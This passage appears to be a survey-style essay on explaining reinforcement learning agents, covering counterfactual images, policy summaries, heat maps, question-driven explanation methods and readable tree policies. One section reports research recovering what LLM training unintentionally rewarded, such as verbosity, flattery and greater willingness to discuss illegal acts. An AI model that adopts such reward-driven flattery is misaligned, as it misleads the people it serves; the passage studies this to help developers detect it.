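Changing the scene until the agent acts differently can help a viewer find the reason for its action. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) defines a counterfactual state as one that differs as little as possible from the real state but makes the agent choose another action. In the paper's Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots, but with one enemy removed, it moves right. The viewer learns that this enemy was a reason for the original action, which a heat map could only suggest.

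Drawing such an image requires several networks. An encoder compresses the screen into a short code, and a second network is trained to predict the agent's action from that code. The encoder is trained to make this prediction fail, so the code keeps the general scene but loses whatever determined the action. A generator then learns to redraw the screen from the code and the agent's action probabilities. To get a counterfactual, the user raises the probability of another action and runs the generator with the new probabilities.

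The weakness of this training is that it doesn't directly check whether the new image would change the agent's action. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) fed such images to five agents, which took the intended action in only 17% to 28% of cases. Their own method sorts recorded screens by the action the agent takes, then trains a generator to translate screens from one group to another, like turning photographs of horses into zebras. The new screen must look real, a companion network must assign it to the new action, and translating it back must restore the original. These images produced the intended action in 46% to 70% of cases.

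One of their examples resolves an ambiguity that a heat map would leave open. A Ms. Pac-Man agent doesn't take the shortest path to a pill. It may be avoiding a ghost, or it may not have recognised the path. In the counterfactual image the ghost is gone, and the agent takes the path.

Even the better method often fails, so an engineer should run the agent on every generated image and discard those that don't change the action. This check is imperfect because the agent normally sees four successive frames, which show movement, but the generator draws only one. Huber, Demmler and colleagues repeat that frame four times, so the agent reacts to a scene in which nothing moves.

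Neither method explains how the agent could have reached the altered scene. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) addresses this with a model that predicts backwards in time to generate an earlier state from which the agent would have taken the action the user expected. Participants in a study found the cause of an agent's failure more easily with the model's help.

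### Choosing which moments to show

A heat map or a counterfactual image is a local explanation because it applies to one state. Watching the agent gives a more global view, but most of a long recording is uneventful. A policy summary is a short set of clips, and the main problem is how to select them.

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select moments in which the choice of action matters most according to the agent's own forecasts. The importance of a state is the gap between its highest and lowest Q-value:

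$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, HIGHLIGHTS measures a state's importance by the same quantity that VIPER uses to decide which states a tree must get right. HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent through many episodes and keeps a list of clips ranked by importance. When a new state is more important than the lowest-ranked one on the list, its clip replaces that one. In the original experiments, a summary had five clips of 40 states each. The last ten states of each clip came after the important one, so viewers could see what led up to it and what followed. A minimum distance between clips prevents overlap.

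A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also removes near-duplicates. It compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. Suppose a Ms. Pac-Man summary has room for two clips, and the agent passes through these four moments:

| Moment | Q-values of the four moves | Highest minus lowest | Highest minus second highest |
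|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 52, 51, 50, 48 | 4 | 1 |
| Ghost at a junction | 60, 58, 30, 5 | **55** | 2 |
| Same junction, later | 58, 55, 30, 8 | 50 | 3 |
| Edible ghost close by | 70, 40, 38, 35 | 35 | **30** |

HIGHLIGHTS keeps both visits to the junction, although they look almost the same. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV leaves out the second visit because it resembles the first and is less important, and includes the edible ghost instead.

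The last column shows a change that Huber, Weitz and colleagues made for Atari agents. Their version of the game had nine actions, some of them nearly interchangeable, and two of their three agents clearly neglected certain actions. The Q-values of neglected actions can be arbitrarily low, so the lowest value is useless as a measure. They instead used the gap between the Q-values of the two best actions. However, the table shows that this measure can underrate a dangerous moment. At the junction, two moves are about equally good and a third is nearly fatal, but the importance is only 2.

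Both measures favour dramatic moments, so a summary can leave out ordinary faults, such as a car that drifts a little on every straight road. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may behave alike in their most important states, and so have similar summaries, even though one is much better overall. Because the measures use the agent's own Q-values, a summary may also miss the agent's worst mistakes. For example, an agent that hasn't learned that ghosts are dangerous will give similar Q-values to fleeing from a ghost and walking into it. An engineer looking for faults should therefore add clips chosen another way, for instance from just before each large loss of reward. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) offers criteria beyond the gap in Q-values and a way to show whole sequences that lead from one relevant state to another.

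Viewers also have to find the pattern in the clips themselves. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to do this instead. Software describes every observation and action of 50 episodes in words, and the language model writes a summary. According to the summary for an agent that had to avoid moving obstacles, the agent turned away reliably but took detours when obstacles were close together, which five clips might not have shown. However, someone has to write the captioning software, which is hard for camera images, and the language model may describe behaviour that never happened.

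### Heat maps on top of a summary

A clip shows only what the agent did, and a heat map shows only what it responded to, so Huber, Weitz and colleagues combined the two. They recorded 10,000 steps of play for each of three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards, selected five moments with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and overlaid the heat map on each frame in green. The agents chose a new action only at every fourth frame, so the software blended one map into the next to reduce flicker.

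Combining heat maps with selected clips makes sense because someone has to choose which states to show heat maps for, and an arbitrary choice may contain nothing of interest. Huber and colleagues found that the maps helped identify what an agent attends to, such as the position of Pac-Man, and the clips helped identify its goals, such as power pills. For their participants, however, the choice of clips mattered more than the heat maps. One likely reason is that a moving heat map is hard to follow while the game is also moving, so a few still frames with maps may work better than a video.

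### Agents that act from camera images

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try to make heat maps less dependent on the viewer's impression by adding up the saliency inside each object and tracking the totals through training. In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and a related method, QR-DQN, ended with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with two other algorithms, A2C and PPO. This difference pointed to a weakness that didn't show in the scores, where QR-DQN did about as well as A2C and PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward, while the others played on as before.

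They also applied the method to a simulated arm with 26 muscles that had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a display. The agent relied more on its sense of the arm's position than on vision, probably because the buttons never moved. Agents trained with moving buttons relied more on seeing them, but scored far lower (−4.5 against 76.4) because the task was harder.

Robots increasingly use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many of these models learn from recorded demonstrations rather than rewards, but their decisions raise the same questions. *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) presents heat maps for a model that starts from random movements and refines them in 32 steps. The method scores the relevance of image regions, words and the robot's own sensors at every step, then averages the scores.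 When the robot had to turn a tap clockwise, the highlighted area moved to the gripper and the handle as the arm arrived, and the highest-scoring word changed from "faucet" to "clockwise". On one set of 50 simulated tasks, hiding the highest-scoring 10% of image regions cut the success rate to 18.8%, compared with 65.8% when random regions were hidden.

Other 2026 methods use measurements or experiments rather than a viewer's impression of the heat map. *VLA-Trace* (2026) compares the most strongly attended regions with the true outline of the target object, which a simulator can supply. A poor match could mean that the robot relies on the wrong object or that the map is wrong, so it is a reason to investigate further. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) divides a successful run into phases, alters one type of input in a phase, and lets the robot continue from the resulting state. This attributes the outcome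 of the task to the camera, the instruction or the body sensors, which a map of a single frame can't do. For game agents, *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) measures how concentrated gradient maps are at different image resolutions.

The maps of Agrawal and colleagues also show a problem specific to newer image networks, which is that they highlight corners of the image that have nothing to do with the task. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to the known tendency of vision transformers, the type of network used here, to store information about the whole scene in patches with little content of their own. If so, the maps correctly show that the robot uses those patches, but a viewer sees only bare background there. To read a heat map, an engineer has to assume that the network uses what is visible at the bright spot, and that assumption may not hold for these networks.

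## The case for starting from the user's question

The arguments for trees, scores and heat maps are mostly based on the agent, specifically what inputs it gets and whether a short policy can replace its network. Other researchers start from the person who needs the explanation and choose a method only once they know what that person wants to find out. Several people may have questions about the same agent, so one application can need several methods.

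In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), for example, trained an agent to move bikes between five docking stations in a simulation modelled on New York's bike-sharing scheme. People return more bikes than they rent at S2 and S5, while S3 and S4 often run out. At each step the agent receives 38 numeric inputs, including the number of bikes at each station, the weather and the type of day. It chooses a station to take bikes from, a station to send them to, and how many to move, up to ten. It loses 100 points for each missing bike and 0.01 for each bike moved. After training, it sent the most bikes to S4, mainly from S2.

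### Who is asking

A developer, a dispatcher, a rider and an auditor would probably ask different questions about such an agent if a city used it. This expectation is based on what their roles require, not on interviews with them.

A developer who sees the agent send bikes to a full station wants to know which input led to the mistake, and whether something in the training caused it. Developers know what the 38 numbers mean and can spend a day on one decision, so they can work with a long list of scores. Most existing methods suit them. Gajcin and colleagues complain that the field mainly offers low-level, task-specific information for developers. Saulières describes five sets of visual tools for inspecting policies, four of them built to help experts debug.

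The dispatcher is a trained operator who knows the city but not the network and has to approve a transfer before the truck leaves. Typical questions are why the bikes should come from S2 and not S5, and whether S4 will run out tonight if the truck stays where it is. The dispatcher may not have time to read an explanation. Saulières describes a system by Li and colleagues that takes this into account by treating an explanation as having a content, an effect and a cost, and giving one only when necessary.

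A rider who finds an empty station wants to know what would have led to a different result and what to do next time. Seeing 38 scores would not help the rider with either. Research on algorithmic recourse addresses similar questions for decisions such as loans and treatments, by looking for actions a person could take to get a different decision. Saulières found only one work in reinforcement learning that draws directly on this research.

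The auditor wants to know whether the agent leaves some neighbourhoods short of bikes more often than others, and whether it ever takes an action that the rules forbid. These questions cover thousands of decisions, so even a perfect explanation of one transfer would hardly help. Statistical model checking is a better match because it tests a stated property on many simulated runs and reports how confident one can be in the result. Saulières recommends that researchers study it more.

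These roles overlap. A developer may well ask the same questions as an auditor, so a job title is only a first guess at what someone wants to know. In work that Saulières reviews, Soni (2024) has the software infer the type of user.

### What researchers have explained so far

Saulières classifies methods by what they explain and how, which suits this approach. A method can explain the whole policy, a particular sequence of steps, or one action. The survey includes 176 works on policies, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences, with some works in more than one category. Saulières suspects that the imbalance comes from research on classifiers, which have no sequences to explain.

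The 54 readable policies and 34 surrogates make up half of the policy works. The largest group of readable policies is hierarchical policies (20 works), in which an upper policy chooses a subtask and a lower one carries it out. Another 12 works use rules and ten use decision trees. A further 49 works make the task readable instead of the policy. For example, Bewley and Lécué learn a reward function from people's preferences between pairs of runs and write it as a tree, so a user can read what the agent is rewarded for. Policy summaries account for 29 works and visual analysis for ten.

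These counts overstate how much research has gone into explaining policies. By Saulières's descriptions, about 30 of the 176 works mainly aimed at something else, such as better performance, and count only because their results happen to be readable. The selection also stops at 2024.

To explain single actions, 54 works score or mark the inputs that mattered, and 31 describe what the agent expects the action to lead to. Only five of the 54 construct a situation in which the agent would have acted differently. Researchers have therefore studied the dispatcher's "why not" and the rider's "what if" questions much less than the developer's "which input" question.

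### From question to method

The table matches six common questions to methods, with the bike agent as the example.

| Question | Example | Methods to consider | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | Why send eight bikes from S2 to S4? | SHAP or LIME scores; a path through a tree; a saliency map | Named inputs, or an image for the map |
| Why not that one? | Why not take them from S5? | Reward decomposition; comparison of predicted outcomes | A reward with meaningful parts, or a way to predict outcomes |
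| What if the situation differed? | What would have to change for the bikes to stay at S2? | Counterfactual scenarios; a readable policy | A simulator or many recorded states |
| What will happen next? | Will S4 run out this evening? | Predicted states and their probabilities; simulated futures | A model of the environment, or long experience of it |
| How does it behave overall? | Which stations does it usually supply? | Policy summaries; a readable policy; a graph of typical states | Recorded episodes |
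| What is it trying to achieve? | How does it weigh shortages against transport? | Reward decomposition; trajectory explanations | Access to the separate parts of the reward |

To answer "What will happen next?", Saulières and co-workers reduce the possible futures to the best case, the worst case and the most probable one. A dispatcher could read these in a few seconds. Cruz and colleagues have the agent record, during training, how often it reached its goal from each state and in how many steps, so that it can report a probability of success for each action. To explain overall behaviour, Topin and Veloso draw a graph in which each node is a group of similar states with the same action, and each arrow gives the probability of moving to another group.

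The pairings in the table come mostly from reasoning about what each method computes. Experiments could test them, but of the 238 works that Saulières counts as directly about explanation, only 55 compare their method with another, and only 55 include a user study. The survey therefore lists comparisons and user studies among the field's main needs, along with agreed measures of quality and better interfaces.

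Users don't think in terms of method names, so someone or something has to translate their questions into methods. *TalkToAgent* argues that software should recognise the intent behind a question and choose the method automatically. A language model can do this, but if it misreads the question, the user may get a correct answer to a different question and not notice. PolicyExplainer, an interface that Saulières describes, avoids this risk by offering fixed questions ("Why?", "Why not?" and "When?"), but users can't ask anything else.

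### Finding the change that would alter a decision

Some "what if" questions need no explanation method. To find out whether the bike agent would make the same transfer in the rain, an engineer can change the weather input and run the network again. It is harder to start from a different decision and find a situation that would have produced it. EARL, a software library by Gajcin and colleagues, has four methods for doing this.

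One of the four methods was developed by Huber, Demmler and colleagues for game screens. It learns from recorded states, and Gajcin and colleagues adapted it to tables of numbers. The other three are versions of RACCER, a search method that runs the simulator to look for a state the agent could reach. RACCER gives priority to states that are few actions away, lie on a path the policy is likely to take, and would be reached reliably despite chance events.

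The original version of RACCER searches a tree of possible action sequences. RACCER-Advance starts from the present and searches for future changes that could bring about a different decision, which is useful to a dispatcher who can still act. RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and looks for what would have had to be different in the past, which suits an investigator.

Gajcin and colleagues tested all four on 100 states in which the choice of action mattered most.

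| Method | Time per explanation | Possible scenarios | Share of inputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from recorded states | Under 1 millisecond | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER, tree search | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

The learned method is fast only after more than half a day of training, and 18% of its scenarios broke simple rules, such as a limit on how many bikes a station can hold. Software could filter these out. The share of inputs changed, shown in the last column, is a more serious problem for a rider or a dispatcher. Even the best method changed 31% of the inputs, or about 12 of 38, and no one can tell from a scenario with 12 differences which of them mattered.

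The test was also easier than answering the dispatcher's question. It accepted any scenario that changed the action, so a change from eight bikes to seven would count. "Why not S5?" requires a scenario that leads to that particular alternative. Gajcin and colleagues leave testing whether the scenarios help users to future work.

### Explaining a named behaviour

The auditor's question about neglected neighbourhoods concerns a pattern, so neither a single action nor the whole policy is the right thing to explain. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that plays the same song for 10% of requests. The song is a reasonable choice each time, so there is nothing to explain about any one decision. An explanation of the entire policy would make the pattern hard to find among everything else the service does.

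Their solution is to define a behaviour as a number that anyone can compute from the policy. For a car that follows too closely, the measure is

$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D_{\text{close}}}\big[\,1 - \pi(\text{slower} \mid o)\,\big]$$

where *D*_close is a fixed collection of situations in which the car is near the one ahead, and π(slower | *o*) is the probability that the policy slows down in situation *o*. If the collection has three situations and the policy slows down with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the measure is the average of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, which is 0.4. The auditor could define a similar number for the bike agent, such as the average probability of sending bikes to S3 when S3 is short. "Why does it neglect S3?" then becomes "why is this number low?"

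Rachum and colleagues propose three ways to answer such a question, each adapted from an existing method. The first traces which training experiences raised or lowered the behaviour measure. The second uses Shapley values to divide the measure among the inputs, as Beechey and colleagues did with the return. The third finds the smallest change to the policy that would bring the measure to a chosen level, and the user then inspects where the new policy acts differently.

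They haven't implemented any of the three, so for now the method defines and measures behaviours without explaining them. To demonstrate it, they trained an agent to drive on a simulated motorway and built a measure from six situations in which its choice led to a crash two steps later. The agent first learned to slow down and keep right, which raised its survival rate from 0.04 to 0.85. It then learned to speed up again and crashed more often, because the added reward for speed outweighed the penalty for the extra crashes. In this simple case, reading the reward was enough to explain the behaviour.

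Choosing the situations is difficult. A measure of overtaking that uses situations 20 metres behind another car may give a low score to a policy that overtakes just as often but pulls out at 10 metres. An auditor who relies on the score should therefore also look at recorded behaviour.

### Behaviour that serves competing goals

Some agents have several goals and take instructions on how to weigh them. A user may ask which parts of such an agent's behaviour serve which goal. *TREX* addresses this question for simulated robots, including one that runs and must balance speed against energy use.

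The method records an expert agent for 25 episodes and cuts the recordings into stretches of 20 steps. A network encodes each stretch, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones. The method then trains one copy of the agent on all the recordings and each further copy on all but one group. If a copy is faster but uses more energy than the one trained on all the recordings, the behaviour in the missing group presumably favoured saving energy. The table shows the returns for the running robot with equal weight on both goals.

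| Recordings used to train the copy | Return for speed | Return for saving energy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| All except short, slow hops | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| All except one group of long, fast strides | 1,273 | 2,360 |
| All except another group of long, fast strides | 2,206 | 2,004 |

The first two omissions fit what the videos show. Without slow hops the copy ran faster, and without the first group of fast strides it used less energy. The last row doesn't fit, because leaving out fast strides made the copy faster. A developer would have guessed wrong about that group from the videos alone, and couldn't have told what it contained from the returns alone.

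The results also call for caution because they describe imitations of the expert, and even the copy trained on all the recordings earned about 10% less for speed than the expert did. When speed had three quarters of the weight, leaving out a group never changed either return by more than 5%. The method also requires training another copy for each group, which rules it out for a dispatcher but not for a developer comparing settings before release.

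### Causal graphs for a strategy game

A viewer who sees a unit attack in a strategy game learns little about the plan behind it. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) explains such plans with a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that more of A leads to more or less of B. In MicroRTS, a simple game in which players gather resources and destroy their opponent's units, the nodes are quantities such as the number of blue barracks or red heavy units.

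For every pair of quantities, A and B, the method trains a statistical model to predict how B will change, given A and all the other quantities. It then compares the predictions for two values of A while everything else stays the same. If at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign, it draws an arrow from A to B. A global graph covers all the recorded games, and a local one covers a single moment. In one local graph, arrows ran from blue barracks to blue ranged units, and from those units to a drop in red heavy units. A few steps later, a ranged unit from the new barracks destroyed a red heavy unit.

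Zhang and colleagues tested the local graphs with eight players who each had more than seven years' experience of such games. The players saw a moment in a game and chose from several options to predict what would happen a few steps later. Each player answered different questions with and without the graph. With the graph, they got eight of eight predictions right. Without it, they could look at SHAP values and earlier moments in the game, and got four of eight right.

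Zhang and colleagues rightly call the study exploratory, since it rests on so few answers. They also asked the players a question that suits a graph better than SHAP values, which don't predict what will happen to the red units. The result is some evidence for matching the method to the question, but it doesn't show that graphs are better than SHAP values in general. The graphs weren't always easy to read, either. One player saw arrows showing that heavy and ranged units each reduced the other, and thought they were a contradiction until the experimenter explained that the agent was trading one off against the other.

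The arrows describe regularities in how the agent and its opponent play. Zhang and colleagues state that the arrows don't recover the network's internal reasoning. An arrow can also be wrong if the experts who chose the quantities left out one that influences both quantities the arrow connects.

### Language models: what did the training reward?

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The model's response is the action, and the reward usually comes from a reward model, a second network that scores responses. The pressing question is often what the training rewarded, because nobody can tell by inspecting the reward model either. For example, a developer who wanted helpful answers may have rewarded long or flattering ones.

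Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, try to recover the rewarded qualities in plain words. They compare versions of the model saved during training and approximate the reward as a weighted combination of a few objectives, such as "increase response length and verbosity". The method adds objectives one at a time. In each round, it picks the prompts where the current objectives predict the reward least accurately, and another language model describes how the responses to those prompts changed. The method keeps the description that most improves the prediction, as long as other language models can score responses by it consistently and the scores follow a steady trend through training.

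Chen and colleagues then trained new models on the recovered objectives alone, and these reached more than 90% of the original model's reward. In a test with a public reward model for helpfulness, the method showed that training had also made the model more willing to discuss illegal or unethical acts. The method found some unintended objective in 58.8% of 34 trials. Asking a language model once to list the objectives never found one, and using a list of 15 objectives written in advance found one in 44.1%. A developer should run the method several times because a single run can easily miss the problem.

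The explanations were less clear to people than these figures suggest. Chen and colleagues showed participants example responses and asked them to pick the objective from four options. Participants chose correctly 39.9% of the time, compared with 25.5% for randomly selected examples. An outside auditor would also need the saved versions and the reward scores, which normally only the developer has.

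### Questions nobody thought to ask

One objection to starting from the user's question is that users may not know what to ask. Nobody would have asked why Bewley and Lawry's lander shuffled along the ground until their plots showed that it did. Chen and colleagues make the same point about language models, and their method starts without a list of objectives because people can't list every objective in advance.

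The objection is sound, but it mainly affects the order of work. A policy summary or a search for unexplained changes can come first and give people something to ask about. Giving people only a box for questions would be a mistake, particularly if they are auditors, whose job is to find problems that others have missed.

A question may also rest on a false belief. A dispatcher who asks why the agent ignores S5 may not know that S5 is closed for repairs, and wouldn't learn this from scores for the 38 inputs. In research on automated planning, Sreedharan and colleagues explain a plan by listing the fewest corrections to the user's understanding of the task that would make the plan look sensible. Saulières would like to see more such ideas in reinforcement learning.

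Even a well-informed question can have several true answers. Rachum and colleagues use the example of a barn that burns down. "Because there was oxygen" is true but useless, since the owner wants to know why this barn burned when others nearby didn't. The useful answer is that there was a cigarette in the hay. The relevant cause depends on the unstated alternative. "Why eight bikes from S2 to S4?" could mean why eight and not two, why S2 and not S5, or why now and not tonight, and each version has its own answer. An interface can remove much of this ambiguity by asking the user to name the alternative.

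Even then, a question can have more than one true answer. The agent might have left the bikes at S2 if the weather had been worse, and also if S4 had been fuller. All four methods in EARL returned one scenario per decision in the bike test, so a user would see one of these reasons and could easily take it for the only one. A company could also pick the most flattering true answer. Users should therefore get several different scenarios where they exist, and an auditor, not the company, should choose the alternatives to compare.

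## What a readable policy costs in performance

With a readable policy, the bike agent's users can answer several of the questions they might have. A dispatcher can trace what the policy would do in an altered situation, and an auditor can search it for forbidden actions. The usual objection is that a readable policy earns less reward than the network it replaces. Kohler and colleagues tested this objection most broadly, using their roughly 40,000 distilled policies to compare reward with readability on 16 tasks.

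### Fifteen kinds of small policy

Eight of the tasks are classic control problems such as Lunar Lander. Four are simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator, and four are Atari games in which the agent receives the positions of objects instead of the screen. For each task, Kohler and colleagues took a trained network from a public collection and fitted 15 kinds of policy to its actions. One was linear, like the earlier Mountain Car policy. Ordinary decision trees and oblique trees, whose tests combine several inputs, came in five sizes each, from 4 to 128 nodes. The other four were networks with layers of 2 to 16 neurons. These belong in the comparison because a tiny network may be easier to read than a huge tree.

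The copies almost always matched their teachers' performance on the classic control tasks, but even the best copying procedure fell short on average on the robot tasks and the games. There is also much less evidence for the games, since only 400 of the policies are for Atari, compared with about 35,000 for classic control and 5,000 for robots.

### Time and bytes as stand-ins for readability

Having people read 40,000 policies would be impractical, so Kohler and colleagues used two proxies for simulatability. They measured the time per decision and the policy's size in bytes, which stands for the effort of reading the whole policy.

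A decision tree can be easier to work by hand than a neural network but longer to read. A lander tree with 128 leaves, seven levels deep, takes seven comparisons per decision, but the whole tree contains 127 comparisons. A network with two hidden layers of four neurons needs 64 multiplications per decision, yet it consists of only 76 numbers.

Timing comparisons are fair only if all the policies are in the same form. Standard software runs a network's multiplications in bulk and a tree's comparisons one at a time, and it adds delays unrelated to the policy. Unfolding the policies into plain Python removes these differences. Without unfolding, policies of the same kind got almost the same measurements whatever their size, which contradicts user studies in which size mattered. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by some of the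 same researchers, reports that oblique trees with 64 tests took 236 microseconds per decision in a standard library's format but only 79 as plain Python.

### No kind of policy wins everywhere

On Lunar Lander, Kohler and colleagues could simplify the policy up to a point without losing reward. The best trade-off by either measure came from a small network on Lunar Lander and from a tree on Pong. On Pong, only fairly simple policies reached the 14 points that counted as solving the game, probably because a simple policy can copy fewer of its teacher's accidental habits.

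None of the policies solved Seaquest, which has 180 inputs, even though the teacher scored at least the 2,000 points required. This result covers only small policies copied from one type of teacher. A tree with far more than 128 nodes might have solved the game, but it would be hard to read.

The number of inputs matters most for readability, but much more for time per decision than for size. Kohler and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict both measurements from seven properties of the task, whose importances add up to 100. For time per decision, the number of inputs had an importance of 80.87, followed by the length of the teacher's episodes at 11.39. For size, the number of inputs had an importance of only 35.52, followed by the margin between the teacher's reward and the solving threshold (17.37) and the teacher's reward itself (16.80).

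Sixteen tasks are few for such an analysis, and part of the result follows from the number of operations each policy performs. A linear policy multiplies every input by a weight, so 180 inputs slow it down even if the game is easy, whereas an ordinary tree can leave out the inputs it doesn't need. The number of inputs is a useful warning, but an engineer still has to try several kinds of policy on the task.

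### Does a fast program mean an understandable one?

Kohler and colleagues support their measurements with three checks. Trees rate as more readable than networks when measured by time per decision, which agrees with user studies of classification models. If size is the measure, a compact network can rate as more readable than a tree, as the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton had argued it should. Networks that were simpler by either measurement were also quicker to verify.

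These checks are weaker than they seem, because none of them had a person read a policy. The first two show that the measurements match broad expectations about trees and networks, but choosing between two trees requires finer distinctions. The third covered only networks, where verification time and running time both grow with the number of weights, so their agreement is little evidence of how easily a person could read a policy.

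The tasks that are hard for a processor also differ from those that are hard for a person. A processor multiplies −30.830 by 0.02 about as easily as it compares two numbers, but most people don't. Names don't affect its speed, so the Ms. Pac-Man tree that tests "feature 13" would run quickly despite the unclear name. Kohler and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with loops. A person can read "for every enemy, check the distance" at a glance, but the instruction grows with the number of enemies on the screen when it is written out step by step.

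Other substitute measures have similar gaps. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, count a tree's leaves, but acknowledge that people may find a larger tree easier to understand if its inputs are clearer. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, count parameters and have six language models rate the policies, but have yet to check those ratings against human judgement. All these measures are better at ruling policies out than at approving them, because nobody will work through thousands of operations by hand to follow one decision, but a policy that takes only ten may still be hard to understand.

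### How much reward counts as a loss

Ringer and Tokic distilled ten networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. On seven tasks, the tree scored close to the original network. On Lunar Lander it scored higher, with 233 points against the network's 149. The two large drops were on simulated robots. The tree scored 5,023 points against the network's 8,898 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and 1,815 against 3,917 on Walker2d, a walking robot.

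Whether those trees "solve" their tasks depends on the threshold. Kohler and colleagues set it at 3,000 points for HalfCheetah, so a tree that earns 44% less reward than the network would still pass. For Walker2d they chose 2,000, while Ringer and Tokic chose 1,500, and the same tree fails the first threshold but passes the second. Any claim that a readable policy solves a task should therefore include the network's score.

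Average reward can mislead too. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) describes a lander program that a language model wrote and improved over many rounds. The program averaged 144 points, compared with 214 for a network trained on about as much experience. But the program landed successfully in 70% of flights, compared with 60% for the network, whose higher average came from more consistent flights. Someone who cares mainly about safe landings might prefer the program.

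Ringer and Tokic also measured how the reward changes as a tree shrinks. Their pruning method runs the policy, counts how often it visits each node, removes the least visited nodes and tests the reward again. If the reward falls too far, the method restores the nodes responsible, because a rarely used branch may be the one that prevents a crash. For most tasks, the reward held up until the tree shrank to a certain size, then dropped sharply. On the continuous lander, the full tree of 1,024 leaves earned 237 points, a pruned tree with 121 leaves earned 137, and one with 32 leaves earned 206. Results varied so much between flights that some of this unevenness may be chance.

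### Copying a tree or training it directly

A distilled tree can lose reward because no small tree performs well enough, or because distillation failed to find one that does. Mansour and colleagues, whom Kohler and colleagues cite, proved that a small oblique tree can always solve a certain type of maze perfectly. But even when a good tree exists, it can be hard to find. According to *SPOT* (2025), finding the best tree policy is generally NP-hard, which means no known method can do it quickly for every large task.

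Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) skipped the copying in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* and trained trees by trial and error with PPO, a standard algorithm for training networks. This is difficult because a comparison such as "speed above 0.3" jumps from no to yes, so a slight change to the threshold usually has no effect and gives the algorithm no direction for adjusting it. Their method, SYMPOL, uses the hard yes or no when the agent acts, but a smooth curve when calculating how to adjust the tree. A network estimates future rewards during training, but the finished policy doesn't need it.

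SYMPOL avoids the drop in performance between the trained policy and the one people read because both are the same tree. Marton and colleagues measured this drop with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, where anything above 0.8 counts as large. It was 2.5 to 3.4 for distilled trees and practically zero for SYMPOL. SYMPOL's trees were also small, averaging about 50 nodes. On Pendulum, where the agent swings up a pole and scores closer to zero are better, SYMPOL scored −323, compared with −854 for the better of two distilled trees and −191 for the network.

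On Lunar Lander, SYMPOL's tree scored −57 while the neural network scored 241. Marton and colleagues suggest that trees that test one input at a time suit tasks made of distinct categories better than tasks governed by physics. Their results in simple grid worlds fit this explanation. In a grid world with a gap in a wall of lava, SYMPOL scored 0.95 and the network 0.76.

Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, changed both the training and the tests, so that each test weighs all the inputs together. For tasks with a fixed list of actions, they represent the tree as a network that always chooses the same action as the tree, so ordinary training works without the smooth substitute. The table compares the results on the standard lander, which counts as solved at 200 points.

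| Study | Readable policy | Its reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marton and colleagues | Distilled tree, one input per test, depth 8 | −150 | 241 |
| Marton and colleagues | Directly trained tree, one input per test, depth 7 | −57 | 241 |
| Ringer and Tokic | Distilled tree, up to 1,024 leaves | 233 | 149 |
| Panda and colleagues | VIPER tree, depth 5 | 87 | 245 |
| Panda and colleagues | Directly trained tree, all inputs in each test, depth 5 | 253 | 245 |

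The studies trained their networks differently, so only comparisons within a study are reliable. Still, using a decision tree on the lander task clearly doesn't require giving up reward. VIPER could also do well in the tests by Panda and colleagues, but it needed more than 1,300 leaves, compared with 32 for direct training.

The leaf count understates how hard the oblique tree is to read, though. Each of its 31 tests has eight weights and a threshold, for a total of 279 numbers. For the two-legged Bipedal Walker, which has 24 inputs and four continuous actions, Panda and colleagues used a tree of depth 7 with a formula for each action in every leaf. It earned 325 points, against 315 for a network. If all the tests and formulas use all the inputs, that tree contains about 16,000 numbers. The networks they compared had the same number of parameters as the trees, so a larger network might have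 earned more. On this task, using the tree hardly reduces the reward, but the tree is difficult to read.

### Faults that the reward hides

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced INTERPRETER, a compromise between the two kinds of test. The method distils a network into a tree that may compare single inputs or the difference between two, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's. People can still put such a test into words. The method first removes inputs that never change, which cut the number of inputs in Seaquest from 172 to 54, and finally turns the tree into a Python program.

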